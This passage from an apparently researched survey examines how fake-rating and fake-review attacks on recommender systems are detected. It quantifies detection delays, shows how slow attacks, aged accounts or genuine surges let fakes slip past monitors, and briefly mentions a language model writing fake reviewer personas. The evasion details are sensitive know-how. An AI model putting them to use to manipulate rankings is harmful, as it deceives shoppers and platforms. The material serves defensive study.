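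### How long a slow attack can stay hidden

The two versions of the 30-rating attack show how much detection depends on how quickly the fakes arrive. If the 20 genuine ratings a day are an average, and ratings arrive independently at a constant rate, the number per day follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here about 4.5. Thirty fakes on one day push the count 6.7 standard deviations above the mean, which would hardly ever happen by chance, whereas one fake a day raises it by only 0.22 standard deviations.

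Adding the days together doesn't help much. Even an operator who knew the exact 30 days of the slow attack would find only 30 extra ratings on top of an expected 600. The standard deviation of the 30-day total is 24.5, so the excess is 1.2 standard deviations. Chance alone produces a total that high in about one month out of nine.

An operator who doesn't know the start date can keep a running score, a method called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"). Each day's score is the logarithm of how much more probable the day's count is at 21 ratings a day than at 20:

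daily score = count × ln(21/20) − 1

A day with 20 ratings scores −0.02, and a day with 30 scores +0.46. The operator adds up the daily scores, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. The time until the alarm depends on two quantities.

- The mean time to false alarm is the average time until the total reaches the threshold when there is no attack. A threshold of ln(100,000) = 11.5 keeps it to at least 100,000 days for one item, or no more than about one false alarm per 100,000 item-days.
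- The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart. Here, it equals the average daily score during the attack: 21 × ln(21/20) − 1 = 0.0246.

The standard approximation for the average detection delay is

delay ≈ ln(mean time to false alarm) / Kullback-Leibler divergence = 11.5 / 0.0246 ≈ 470 days

The attack ends after 30 days, and by then has added an average of about 0.7 to a total that has to reach 11.5. For the burst, the same formula with 50 ratings a day instead of 21 gives a divergence of 15.8 and a delay of less than a day.

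A better method would not help much, because when false alarms are rare, the formula also gives roughly the shortest average delay that any method can guarantee from these counts. Tolerating more false alarms would not help much either, because the delay depends on their frequency only logarithmically. Allowing ten times as many would shorten the delay to about 375 days. With the original false-alarm rate, halving the attack to one fake every two days would roughly quadruple the delay, to more than five years.

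The calculation favors the defender because it assumes that the operator knows both rates exactly, that only the attack changes them, and that the attack continues until the alarm. Real counts also vary more from day to day than a Poisson distribution allows, and doubling the variance would roughly double the delay.

Counting something that is rarer among genuine users does help. In the following table, the attacker adds one fake five-star rating a day from a new account. The figures for genuine five-star ratings are invented.

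| What the operator counts | Genuine per day | With the attack | Divergence | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ratings | 20 | 21 | 0.025 | 470 days |
| Five-star ratings | 5 | 6 | 0.094 | 120 days |
| Five-star ratings from accounts less than a month old | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 18 days |

The last row strongly supports using account data. But an operator who monitors many such counts will get false alarms from each, and an attacker who guesses the rule can let the accounts age before using them.

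### Genuine events that look like attacks

The calculation above counts only false alarms caused by random variation around a constant rate. But a film can get ten times its usual number of ratings in the week it appears on a streaming service, mostly from people who were eager to see it. Christmas films surge every December. A prize or the death of an actor can bring an old film many new ratings overnight, and a scandal can bring many one-star ratings. If one item-day in 1,000 has a genuine surge, 100,000 item-days contain about 100 surges, compared with the single false alarm from random variation. Raising the threshold removes few of these alarms, because the surges are real changes and often larger than an attack.

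In Lathia and colleagues' simulations of the monitor for ratings per user, precision fell as the natural variation in the data increased but hardly depended on the size of the attack. The number of false alarms therefore depends largely on the service, and a threshold that works for one service may be useless for another.

Comparing an item with similar ones can rule out some false alarms. If ratings surge for all Christmas films at once, the season is a better explanation than an attack on one of them. The comparison does not help when news draws attention to a single film, or when real people organise a campaign. When a singer asks fans to rate a new album, thousands of five-star ratings may arrive within hours, many from accounts that have rated little else. The timing and scores resemble a push attack, but the accounts belong to real people who like the singer. The service has to decide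 whether such ratings should count, because no statistical test can settle that.

Text has the same ambiguity. Qi, Zhao and Xue (2026), in *Detecting Abnormal User Feedback Patterns through Temporal Sentiment Aggregation*, use a language model to score the sentiment of individual comments, then combine the scores within time windows and look for statistically significant drops. They suggest the method for detecting both malicious review campaigns and sudden declines in customer satisfaction. On real social media data, the drops it found matched coherent patterns of complaint. Both a faulty product and a competitor's fake reviewers working from the same script would produce such a pattern.

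An attacker can also use a genuine event as cover. If a launch raises an item's ratings from 20 to 200 a day, the standard deviation rises to about 14, and a burst of 30 fake ratings is only 2.1 standard deviations above the expected count instead of 6.7. Even this weaker signal depends on the operator having correctly predicted the 200 ratings. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns, for data streams in general, that an attacker may inject false data during genuine concept drift. Such data can hinder a model's adaptation to the change or exaggerate it.

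### Baselines that absorb the attack

Because tastes change, a monitor cannot compare today's ratings with the same fixed baseline for ever. The usual remedy is a moving average that gives more weight to recent data. Suppose the operator updates the baseline every day like this:

new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × today's count

If an attacker starts adding one fake rating a day, the monitor's baseline absorbs 65 per cent of the increase within ten days and 96 per cent within 30. From then on, the monitor treats the fake ratings as normal.

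A patient attacker can exploit this much further. If the number of fake ratings added each day grows by 0.1 a day, it reaches one after ten days and ten after 100, by which time the attacker has added about 500 in total. Yet on an average day, the daily count never exceeds the previous day's baseline by more than one rating, because the baseline rises as fast as the attack does.

Lathia and colleagues stop updating their moving average when the monitor raises an alarm, which prevents a detected attack from contaminating it. A slow attack raises no alarm, so its ratings continue to enter the average. The researchers argue that attackers would struggle to find the current threshold because it keeps changing. That should deter an attacker who wants to stay just below the threshold, but someone who adds one rating a day doesn't need to know it.

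A baseline that updates more slowly would keep evidence of an attack visible for longer, but it would also raise more alarms about genuine trends. An operator could use a fast baseline to detect sudden bursts and compare each item with its level a year earlier to find gradual changes. The yearly comparison would flag many items that had simply become more popular, so it would mainly help the operator choose which items to investigate with other evidence.

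More sophisticated drift detectors also have weaknesses. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that commonly used methods can miss certain patterns of drift entirely, and constructs data streams that change without setting off an alarm. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* reports that the statistics in existing detectors are so sensitive to disturbances that false data can easily mislead them. Neither paper is specific to recommender systems, but together they suggest that an attacker could either hide a change or cause so many false alarms that the operator stops investigating them.

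### Combining weak evidence across items

If one item provides too little evidence of an attack, an operator can look for accounts that repeatedly rate items whose ratings look slightly abnormal. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, do this in two stages. They first count how many ratings of each value an item received during an interval, ignoring who gave them, and measure how far this distribution is from a reference for the item. Their main measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counted as the share of ratings moved times the number of stars they move. For example, moving 10 per cent of the ratings by two stars gives a distance of 0.2.

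Even genuine ratings never match the reference exactly, so their distance is always a little above zero. Guo and colleagues therefore subtract the distance they would expect from chance. The result is positive for intervals that look distorted and averages zero for ordinary ones. Only then do they look at the accounts:

account score = sum over all intervals of (number of the account's ratings in the interval × evidence for the interval)

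An ordinary active user takes part in many intervals whose positive and negative values tend to cancel out, while a fake account that targets several items keeps collecting positive values.

Guo and colleagues tested this on historical Amazon reviews with simulated manipulation, keeping the fake ratings the same but distributing them among the accounts in different ways. As each account took part in more of the manipulation, the AUC rose from 0.500, which is chance level, to 0.797. In a stricter comparison with clean accounts that had identical activity histories, it was 0.744. When the manipulation changed the spread of an item's ratings but not their average, the method reached an AUC of 0.909 with the Wasserstein distance, while a method based on averages did no better than chance. This result is encouraging for cases like the thriller attack described earlier, which also left the average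 unchanged.

Scores this accurate can help investigators decide whom to examine first, but when only one account in 200 is fake, they are far from accurate enough to justify removing people. The method also does not help against accounts that attackers use once and discard. Guo and colleagues advise against scoring items for which the reference is poor. They do not address changes in the reference distribution over time, so whoever runs the method still has to deal with genuine drift.

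*TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) adds timing to a detector that also uses review text and the network of users, reviews and items. One component examines the gaps between each account's reviews, rather than looking for a burst of reviews on the target item. If an attacker activates only one account a day, but that account writes all its reviews within an hour, its history still contains a burst. To avoid this, the attacker has to spread out each account's activity as well as the campaign.

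Swarup and colleagues tested five attacks on four data sets. The most demanding was Agent4SR, in which a language model invents a person, writes 10 to 20 plausible reviews in that person's voice and gives the target the top rating. Against it, the detector reached an average F1 score of 0.825 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is a perfect score), compared with 0.716 for the best detector that used only text. They report a false positive rate below 4.5 per cent. At their lowest attack size, five fakes per 1,000 genuine users, a rate near that limit would produce about 45 false alarms and catch at most five fakes, so the detector's usefulness there depends heavily on the actual rate. They say the timing signal is characteristic of campaigns that inject profiles in coordinated waves, so part of the detector's advantage may again depend on attackers acting quickly.

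### Signs before the first fake rating

All the detectors above need recorded ratings, but an attack starts earlier, when someone creates or buys the accounts. These accounts may share a device, a network address or a payment card. They may register within a few days of each other and then rate popular filler items for some time before they rate the target. An operator who noticed the group at this stage would raise the alarm before the first rating of the target, so the detection delay would be negative.

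Early evidence of an attack is weak because the attacker's accounts haven't yet done anything that genuine users don't do. Students in a hall of residence share a network and register together every autumn, and many new users start by rating popular films. Blocking accounts for such behaviour would shut out genuine users, so a service might do better to watch them more closely.

It could also delay their influence. Lathia and colleagues' rule of ignoring new accounts until they return is a simple version of this. Suppose instead that the example service keeps ratings from accounts less than a month old out of training for 30 days. The narrowest count in the table above detects the slow attack after 18 days on average, usually before the first fake rating would reach the model. The count of all ratings takes 470 days, so the 30-day delay would make almost no difference. The delay would also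 mean that genuine newcomers' opinions take a month to influence what others see, which would disadvantage new items that appeal mainly to them. An attacker with a larger budget can avoid the delay by buying accounts that are several years old.

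## How long does manipulation last on real platforms?

In the simulations above, the researchers knew when each attack began because they created it. Measuring the delay on a live platform is harder because researchers have to learn the start date without relying on the platform's own detectors. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found start dates on Amazon by watching sellers recruit reviewers.

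### Dating campaigns from outside

The sellers advertised in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020, the researchers found about 23 groups, each with some 16,000 members and 568 new requests, although many people probably belonged to more than one. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and got the money back through PayPal. For about 15 per cent of the products, the seller also paid a commission averaging $6.24.

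From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked sellers' posts roughly at random and found the products on Amazon, which gave a sample of about 1,500 products. He et al. treated a campaign as running from a seller's first post about a product to the last. They collected the products' reviews every day so they could see when a review disappeared.

Both dates are approximate. Ratings began to rise about two weeks before the first post the team saw, so some campaigns had probably started earlier. Sellers typically asked recruits to wait ten days between buying and reviewing, so fake reviews must often have kept arriving after the last post.

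### The campaign is over before the reviews disappear

| | How long it lasted | Counted from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiting campaign | Median 6 days, average 23 | First to last Facebook post |
| Higher weekly ratings | 2 to 4 weeks | First post |
| More reviews and sales | More than 4 weeks | First post |
| Better position in search results | At least 2 months | Last post |
| Fake or suspect review, if Amazon deleted it | Median 53 days, average over 100 | Posting to deletion |

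The average rating of new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars at its peak, weekly reviews roughly doubled, and estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Some of the extra sales were the recruits' own purchases.

The 94 days in UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Amazon's Fake Review Response 94 Days Too Late?* apparently come from subtracting the median campaign length of six days from the average lag of 100, which mixes a median with an average. The article also counts the lag from the start of the campaign, whereas the paper counts it from the posting of each review. The lag was much longer than the campaign whether we compare medians (53 days against six) or averages (over 100 days against 23).

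The lag covers only reviews that Amazon deleted while the researchers were watching. It excludes reviews that Amazon never deleted, and it includes a review posted a month before the researchers stopped watching only if Amazon deleted it within that month. The published figures therefore understate how long reviews survive. The lag may also be longer than the time Amazon took to detect the reviews, because Amazon may have suspected some of them weeks before deleting them.

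Late deletion matters less to a seller who has already recovered the cost of a fake review. He and colleagues work out how many extra sales that takes. If a product sells for $25, costs $15 to make and carries an 8 per cent Amazon commission, refunding the recruit costs the seller the $15 product plus about $4.40 in sales tax, PayPal fees and commission. Each extra genuine sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 sales. If the product costs $20 to make, it takes 8.1 sales. The calculation leaves out the risk of punishment, but it suggests why sellers of cheap goods with high margins might not mind losing a review after 53 days.

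Genuine buyers responded sooner than Amazon typically did. Once recruiting stopped, the share of one-star reviews rose and average ratings fell below their level at the start of the campaign. A service that waits for genuine data to outweigh the fakes therefore does get a correction, but only after customers have made bad purchases.

### A third, 43 per cent or half?

Different versions of the study give different figures for the share of reviews that Amazon deleted. In a December 2020 draft, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2020) wrote that Amazon eventually deleted roughly one third of the reviews of products in the sample. The August 2021 draft gives "roughly half" in its introduction and about 43 per cent in its section on deletions. The final paper, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), appeared in *Marketing Science*, and Proserpio repeated "roughly half" in the publisher's press release,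 *Study examines the impact of fake online reviews on sales* (2022).

The 43 per cent is the best of these figures because He and colleagues explain how they got it, by comparing all the reviews recorded in their daily collection with those still online at the end. "Roughly half" looks like a generous rounding of the same result. The earlier "one third" may come from an earlier cut-off date, since Amazon kept deleting reviews, but they don't explain it in the draft. The lag figures are the same in both drafts, although additional late deletions would normally lengthen the lag, so they may not have recalculated it.

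The 2020 draft also reports a ratio of 0.47, which He and colleagues calculated by dividing the sum of all day-to-day falls in the number of reviews by the sum of all rises. This is not the share of reviews that were deleted, because a day with five new reviews and five deletions counts as no change, and a deleted review may have been posted long before the period began. The ratio was also 0.47 for products for which the team never saw anyone buying reviews. But the number of reviews fell more often for the products in the sample, on 9.6 per cent of days compared with 2.5 per cent for the others.

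These figures don't give the recall of Amazon's detector, because nobody knows how many of the reviews were fake. The 43 per cent is a share of all the products' reviews, including genuine ones. Amazon may also have deleted some reviews for reasons other than fraud, such as merging the listings of two versions of a product. Still, the deleted reviews fit the pattern of paid ones. They averaged 4.65 stars, compared with 4.24 for the rest, and were longer and had more photos. Amazon had marked 98 per cent of them as verified purchases, so that label would not have helped to find them.

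If Amazon deleted 43 per cent of the reviews and half of those deletions came within 53 days of posting, roughly four fifths of the reviews were still online at that point.

### What happened when Amazon acted fast

In mid-March 2020, Amazon deleted reviews at a much higher rate than usual. As a control group, He and colleagues used 74 products whose sellers had just started recruiting paid reviewers then. The total number of reviews for these products barely rose. The researchers compared them with products whose sellers had recruited at other times, after matching the two groups on age, ratings and number of reviews.

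Amazon ranks products by sales, with 1 for the best seller. After recruiting began, the rank number of the control products rose by about 22 per cent, meaning that their sales continued to fall. The rank number of the products that kept their fake reviews fell by about 16 per cent. This difference corresponds to a rank number about 31 per cent lower for the products that kept their fake reviews. The paper's figure of 45.5 per cent is the same difference, expressed as how much higher the control group's number was.

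This is good evidence that fast removal takes away most of the benefit the seller paid for. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the difference vanished, as it should if the purge caused it. But 74 products is a small group, and the purge coincided with the first pandemic lockdowns. The analysis controls for changes that affected all products in a given week, but not for a lockdown that raised demand for some kinds of product and lowered it for others.

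The purge also concentrated on particular reviewers rather than particular products. An account that sells reviews to many sellers leaves more evidence than any single campaign.

### What Amazon counts

He and colleagues could not see reviews that Amazon had stopped before publication, but Amazon publishes its own figures for those. It reported stopping more than 200 million suspected fake reviews in 2020 (*Creating a trustworthy reviews experience*), more than 250 million in 2023 (Amazon, 2024) and more than 275 million in 2024. For 2025, it reported only "hundreds of millions", in a document that Telangana Today covered in April 2026 (*Amazon blocks millions of fake reviews, seizes 15 million counterfeit products*).

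Shoppers never see these reviews, so their delay is zero, and an average over all attempted fakes would be much shorter than 100 days. How much shorter depends on how many fakes got through, which can't be worked out from a count of blocked reviews. The count could rise because sellers are buying more reviews, detection has improved, or Amazon has lowered its threshold for suspicion and is blocking more genuine customers. No outsider has checked the count. Amazon admits that it misses some fakes and asks customers and sellers to report them.

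Amazon's models use links between accounts, sign-in activity and review history, among other signals that public data sets mostly lack.

Amazon may also have mixed incentives. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, modelled how shoppers choose products when they know that some reviews are fake. In their simulations, fake reviews ultimately harm both the platform and its customers. But quiet removal, which UCLA Anderson Review describes as Amazon's current practice, costs the platform more revenue in the short run than any other policy they considered, because it ends the inflated sales without making shoppers trust the ratings more. The most profitable policy in the model is to persuade the public that enforcement is strict while blocking just enough fakes to be believed. These results don't show that Amazon delays deletions on purpose.

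### Lawsuits

Authorities and platforms have also pursued people who buy and sell reviews. In February 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against a weight-loss supplement seller that had allegedly bought reviews on Amazon. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into misleading reviews in May 2020. In 2024, Amazon and Google filed parallel complaints against Bigboostup.com, an alleged broker of fake reviews, in federal courts in Washington state and California.

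A complaint contains one side's allegations, so these cases have so far added little evidence on delay. Brokers' records could add much more, because a broker has to keep track of which accounts it paid, for which product and when. If a court obtained those records and a platform matched them to its own logs, researchers could calculate both recall and detection delay for a real campaign.

### Fake clicks on a large shop

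Most recommenders learn from data that is more like clicks than written reviews. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack called "Ride Item's Coattails", in which groups of fake accounts click on several popular products and also on a poor one. The recommender infers that the products belong together and starts showing the poor one to people interested in the popular ones. The attackers don't have to rate the poor product, and the popular products serve as filler.

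Li and colleagues tested their detector, RICD, on real e-commerce data and report that it finds large numbers of fake clicks quickly. But processing a stored data set quickly doesn't guarantee an alarm soon after the first fake click. If the operator runs the detector once a month, fake clicks can go unnoticed for up to a month, even if each run takes less than an hour.

Two years later, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at Alibaba, called the attack common on Taobao, the company's shopping site, in *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms*. They criticised RICD for using only the pattern of who clicked on what, ignoring data such as the number of purchases, and for requiring manual adjustment. Their detector improved on the F1 score of existing methods by at least 13.8 per cent on this attack. It learns partly from labelled examples of fraud, which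 can only cover fraud that someone has already found, so a campaign that nobody noticed would count as genuine behaviour in both training and testing.

An earlier system, ATF, did run on Taobao. *Online E-Commerce Fraud* reports precision and recall above 97 per cent on two large data sets and an accuracy of 98.16 per cent in the live deployment. If accuracy means the share of all cases classified correctly, the live figure is hard to interpret, because a detector that flagged nobody on the example service would score 99.5 per cent.

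### From reviews to training data

When Amazon deletes a review from a product page, we can't tell from that what happened to the data behind it. To avoid alerting Amazon, sellers told recruits to search for certain keywords and pick out the product from its photo rather than follow a link. Each fake review therefore came with a search, a click and a real purchase. A recommender could learn from all three, and deleting the review's text doesn't remove them.

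The search results in He and colleagues' data are consistent with this. The products rose in the search results during the campaign and had barely fallen two months after it ended, although sales had dropped and Amazon had deleted many of the reviews. He and colleagues conclude that Amazon did not use the search ranking to punish these sellers. Search ranking differs from personalised recommendation, and genuine sales during the campaign may explain part of the effect. Still, this is the closest the field evidence comes to showing manipulation that outlasts the removal of the fake content.

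While fake reviews are online, they can also affect other systems. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, a working paper, argues that fake reviews have a disproportionate influence on the summaries Amazon generates from customer reviews.

On a service that retrains every week, a record that stays in the data for 53 days is used to train seven or eight successive models. Deleting the record doesn't change the current model until the next training run, unless the operator can repair the model directly. A platform can also exclude a suspicious review from training while it decides whether to delete it, so the review could stop affecting recommendations before shoppers stop seeing it. Amazon's deletions don't show whether reviews affected its recommender for more or less time than they were visible to shoppers.

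Every count also leaves out undiscovered campaigns. The 1,500 products come from groups that research assistants could find with Facebook's search box. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands, which may mean that such brands don't buy reviews or buy them through more private channels. Campaigns that are harder for researchers to find are probably also harder for Amazon to find, so their reviews may stay online for much longer than 100 days.

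## How do detectors look for injected profiles?

Most detectors give every account a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. They differ in what they measure and in the information they need beforehand. Some need labelled examples of fake accounts, while others need the identity of the targeted item or an estimate of how many accounts are fake. The operator of a live system often has none of this information, so a detector's recall in an experiment means little unless we know what information the researchers supplied.

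### Hand-made features with a classifier

The classical approach reduces each account to a few statistics and trains a classifier on them. A standard statistic is rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA). It measures how far an account's ratings lie from each item's mean, and it gives more weight to items with few ratings:

RDMA = average over the account's items of (|rating − item's mean| / item's number of ratings)

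Suppose a fake profile gives five stars to a target that has 4 ratings and a mean of 2.5. It also rates two filler items, which have 200 ratings each, and each of these ratings is 0.3 from the item's mean. The target contributes 2.5/4 = 0.625 and each filler 0.3/200 = 0.0015, so the RDMA is 0.628/3, or about 0.21. A genuine user who rates three items one star from their means scores 0.005 if each item has 200 ratings, far below the fake profile. But if the target had 400 ratings, the fake profile would score about 0.003, less than the genuine user.

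The score also depends on when the operator calculates the means. Once 20 such profiles have rated the obscure target, it has 24 ratings with a mean of about 4.6, and each fake's RDMA drops to about 0.007. A genuine user who rated the two fillers as the fakes did but gave the target three stars now scores about 0.023, more than three times as high. The operator could avoid this by using means from before the attack, but would have to know when it began.

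Another common statistic, the degree of similarity, is an account's average similarity to the k accounts most like it. Researchers usually measure similarity by the correlation between two accounts' ratings of the items they have both rated. Fake profiles from the same program tend to resemble each other, so they should get high scores. Suppose k is 25, and fakes have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.4 to the nearest genuine users. Each fake scores 0.9 in an attack with 100 fakes, but only (5 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.4)/25 = 0.5 in an attack with six, because 20 of the 25 accounts most like it are genuine. Choosing k therefore involves guessing the number of fakes.

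A similarity measure can also ignore the rating values and compare only which items two accounts have rated. In *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) divided the number of items both accounts had rated by the number at least one of them had rated, then scored each account by its highest similarity to any other account. They tested this on fake profiles that copy a real user's history and add one to three target items. The score reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97 without labels or knowledge of the target.

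Its average precision, the mean of the precision at each rank where a fake appears, was only 0.50 to 0.57. One likely reason is that the similarity measure is symmetric, so the genuine user whose history the attacker copied also ranks near the top of the list, along with the fake.

A classifier can combine many such statistics, including the time-based ones described earlier. *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Yang, 2015) uses twelve statistics about an account's ratings and eight about its choice of items, such as the share that are popular. The detector learns to predict the item statistics from the rating statistics, and flags accounts for which the prediction is far off. For example, many genuine users rate popular films, but few give all of them the top mark.

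Yang split MovieLens 100K in half, added simulated fakes of the same eight attack types to both halves, and trained the detector on one half. In a nuke version of the bandwagon attack with an attack size of 12.5 per cent, the detector found 91.2 per cent of the fakes at a false positive rate of 11.7 per cent. At these rates, it would flag 456 fakes and 11,700 genuine users on the example service. Yang did not give the detector the target item, but did train it on the kinds of fakes it had to find. It still found few of them when the attack was small.

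Simpler classifiers can do well on the same kind of test. Swarup and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the RDMA, the length of the profile, and a variant of the RDMA that divides by the square of the number of ratings. On MovieLens-1M, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.982 against a mixture of random, average and bandwagon attacks, but it did little better than chance against copied profiles.

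### Principal component analysis

Mehta objected in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* (2007) that the detectors of the time needed a lot of training data and still had low precision. He proposed unsupervised methods that use the structure of the fake profiles.

A well-known method of this kind uses principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises many variables by a few shared patterns. Here each account is a variable, and its ratings of the items are the observations.

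1. Put all accounts' ratings on a common scale and calculate how strongly each pair of accounts varies together across the items.
2. Find the pattern across items that explains as much of this variation as possible. This is the first principal component. Then find the pattern that explains as much as possible of the rest, and so on.
3. Give each account a coefficient for each of the first few patterns, which measures how closely its ratings follow that pattern.
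4. Rank the accounts by how close their coefficients are to zero, and flag a fixed share of them, starting with the closest.

Genuine users tend to rate the same popular films, so they share strong patterns and many of them get large coefficients. A fake profile with fillers from across the catalogue has few items in common with anyone, so it follows none of the main patterns. Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, explain the method by the fakes' similarity to each other, and their plots show the fakes in a tight clump. Similarity explains why the fakes clump together, but they lie near zero because they have so little in common with genuine users.

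Shams and Leith tested PCA on MovieLens 100K with an average attack, an attack size of 5 per cent and fillers from the most popular 60 per cent of films. It found all the fakes, but they had set it to flag 10 per cent of accounts, twice the attack size. An operator who doesn't know the number of fakes would struggle to choose that share. The data contained 943 genuine users and about 47 fakes, so it flagged about 99 accounts, at least 52 of them genuine. On the example service, the same setting would flag 10,050 accounts, at most 500 of them fake. Recall also fell to zero when the fillers came only from the most popular 20 per cent of films.

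### Clustering accounts and spreading suspicion

*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared PCA with a method that clusters accounts and one that spreads suspicion from account to account. The comparison used data on films, news articles and clothing, and six attacks, two classical and four more recent. The paper gives the attack size as 1 per cent, and its percentages imply about 60 fakes in each data set. The table shows recall and then the false positive rate, averaged over the six attacks. Li and colleagues were promoting their own detector, so they had no reason to tune the others carefully.

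| | MovieLens-1M | News (MIND) | Amazon clothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | 21% / 16.8% | 34% / 44.2% | 26% / 31.7% |
| Clustering (GAGE) | 40% / 24.9% | 83% / 5.3% | 89% / 6.5% |
| Spread of suspicion (Catch the Black Sheep) | 95% / 1.6% | 86% / 1.7% | 77% / 1.8% |

On the film data, PCA found 53 per cent of the fake profiles in the random attack and 75 per cent in the bandwagon attack, but none in the four newer attacks. It also flagged at least 16 per cent of genuine users in every case.

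Clustering methods group accounts with similar behaviour and then decide which groups look suspicious. Judging whole groups can reveal fake accounts that look harmless individually, but a wrong decision affects every account in the group. GAGE first turns each account into a vector that reflects its position in the graph of users and items, so that accounts with similar connections get similar vectors. On the film data, it found every fake in the bandwagon attack and none in the random attack, and flagged more than a fifth of genuine users in both cases.

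Even if an algorithm separates the accounts into sensible groups, someone has to decide which group is the attack. Swarup and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 2,095 accounts from a DVD review site into two groups without labels. Treating the smaller group as fake, since fakes are usually a minority, gave an AUC of about 0.61. That group contained about 41 per cent of the accounts, whereas only 273 accounts, or 13 per cent of the total, were fake. A similar method that used labels reached 0.83 to 0.87 on the same data, so the vectors did contain information about which accounts were fake. The algorithm had evidently split the users by some other difference, perhaps taste or activity.

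Spreading suspicion through the user-item graph avoids this problem because the method starts from accounts or ratings that already look suspicious. *Catch the Black Sheep* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2015) proposed it to detect fakes without assuming any particular cheating strategy. According to *IndirectAD* (2025), the method identifies some initial suspicious actions, then repeatedly spreads suspicion from them through the graph.

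In a simplified example, suppose the operator has confirmed one fake account and gives it a score of 1 and every other account 0. Each item then gets the average score of the accounts that rated it, and each account gets the average score of the items it rated. If the fake rated an obscure item with three other raters and a popular item with 999 others, the obscure item scores 0.25 and the popular one 0.001. An account that rated only these two items scores about 0.13. One that rated the obscure item and nine items the fake didn't rate scores 0.025, and one that rated only the popular item scores 0.001. The next round starts from these scores and reaches accounts that share no items with the fake. If the starting suspicion was wrong, it spreads just as easily to honest people with similar tastes.

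Published results for Catch the Black Sheep conflict. Li and colleagues found the high recall shown in the table, but *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) reports a recall of only 1.3 per cent on Yelp reviews.

Much of the difference comes from how many accounts the method flagged. In the Yelp test, its precision was 69 per cent, so it must have flagged about two accounts for every 100 fakes, and its recall could not have exceeded 2 per cent. On Li and colleagues' film data, it flagged about 150 accounts when there were only 60 fakes. On the clothing data, it flagged more genuine users whenever it found fewer fakes, as would happen if it always flagged the same number of accounts. The high recall therefore also depended on flagging a suitable number of accounts.

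*IndirectAD* tested the method against a new attack, and its result can't be explained this way, because AUC does not depend on how many accounts the method flags. The highest AUC was 0.22, far below chance. The method may have initially marked the wrong accounts as suspicious.

Another graph method, FRAUDAR, needs neither labels nor a starting point. It looks for a block of accounts and items with unusually many links between them, giving less weight to links to popular items. If 50 fake accounts all rate the same ten items, the block has 500 links among 60 accounts and items, a ratio of 8.3. The fake accounts can also rate any number of popular filler items without lowering this ratio, because those links lie outside the block. But if they share only one target, the ratio is 50/51, or about 1, and the block hardly stands out.

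In *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, Hooi, Shin and colleagues ran FRAUDAR on a graph of who follows whom on Twitter, with 1.47 billion links. It flagged more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posted tweets showing that they used follower-selling services. This is better evidence than a simulation because the fraud was real and FRAUDAR ran without being given the amount of fraud in advance. However, the result doesn't show what share of all the fraudulent accounts FRAUDAR caught (its recall), and accounts that buy followers leave much denser patterns of links than a campaign for a single product.

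### Semi-supervised detectors

An operator may have a few fakes confirmed through complaints or earlier investigations, and many accounts it knows nothing about. A semi-supervised detector trains a classifier on the known accounts and uses it to estimate how likely each of the others is to be fake. It then retrains on all the accounts, using these estimates as provisional labels, and repeats the process until the estimates stabilize. The detector can learn from the unlabelled accounts about variants that the labelled examples don't include. But if the first classifier mistakes most of the fakes for genuine users, retraining may reinforce the error.

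*Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (2021), which introduced an attack called GOAT, tested PCA, the supervised detector DegreeSAD and the semi-supervised detector SemiSAD. On data from Douban, a Chinese review site, SemiSAD had labelled examples to start from but still failed to find the fake profiles, even those from traditional attacks, at an attack size of 1 per cent. PCA was the least effective of the three overall and found hardly any fakes on data from Ciao, another review site, whatever the attack size.

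### GraphRfi: a detector inside the recommender

Graph neural networks also use the links between users and items, but they learn how to combine the information. GraphRfi, by Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, uses one within a recommender, so that the recommender and the detector train together.

1. Each user starts as a list of features, such as the number of products rated, the share of each star rating, the days between the first and last rating, and the number of "helpful" votes for the user's reviews.
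2. The network updates each user's vector with information from the items the user has rated and the ratings themselves. It updates each item's vector with information from its raters in the same way, and learns how much weight to give each connection.
3. It predicts the ratings from the user and item vectors, and calculates each user's mean squared prediction error.
4. A classifier made of five small decision trees takes the user's vector and prediction error, and estimates the probability that the user is fake.
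5. The recommender gives less weight to the ratings of users who are probably fake.

Training minimises a single quantity:

average over all ratings of [probability that the user is genuine × (actual − predicted rating)²] + λ × classification error

The constant λ balances the two tasks and worked best at 5. With the first term alone, the system could minimize its loss by classifying every user as fake, because every prediction error would then have zero weight. The second term prevents this by comparing the classifier's estimates with the known labels, so GraphRfi cannot work without labels.

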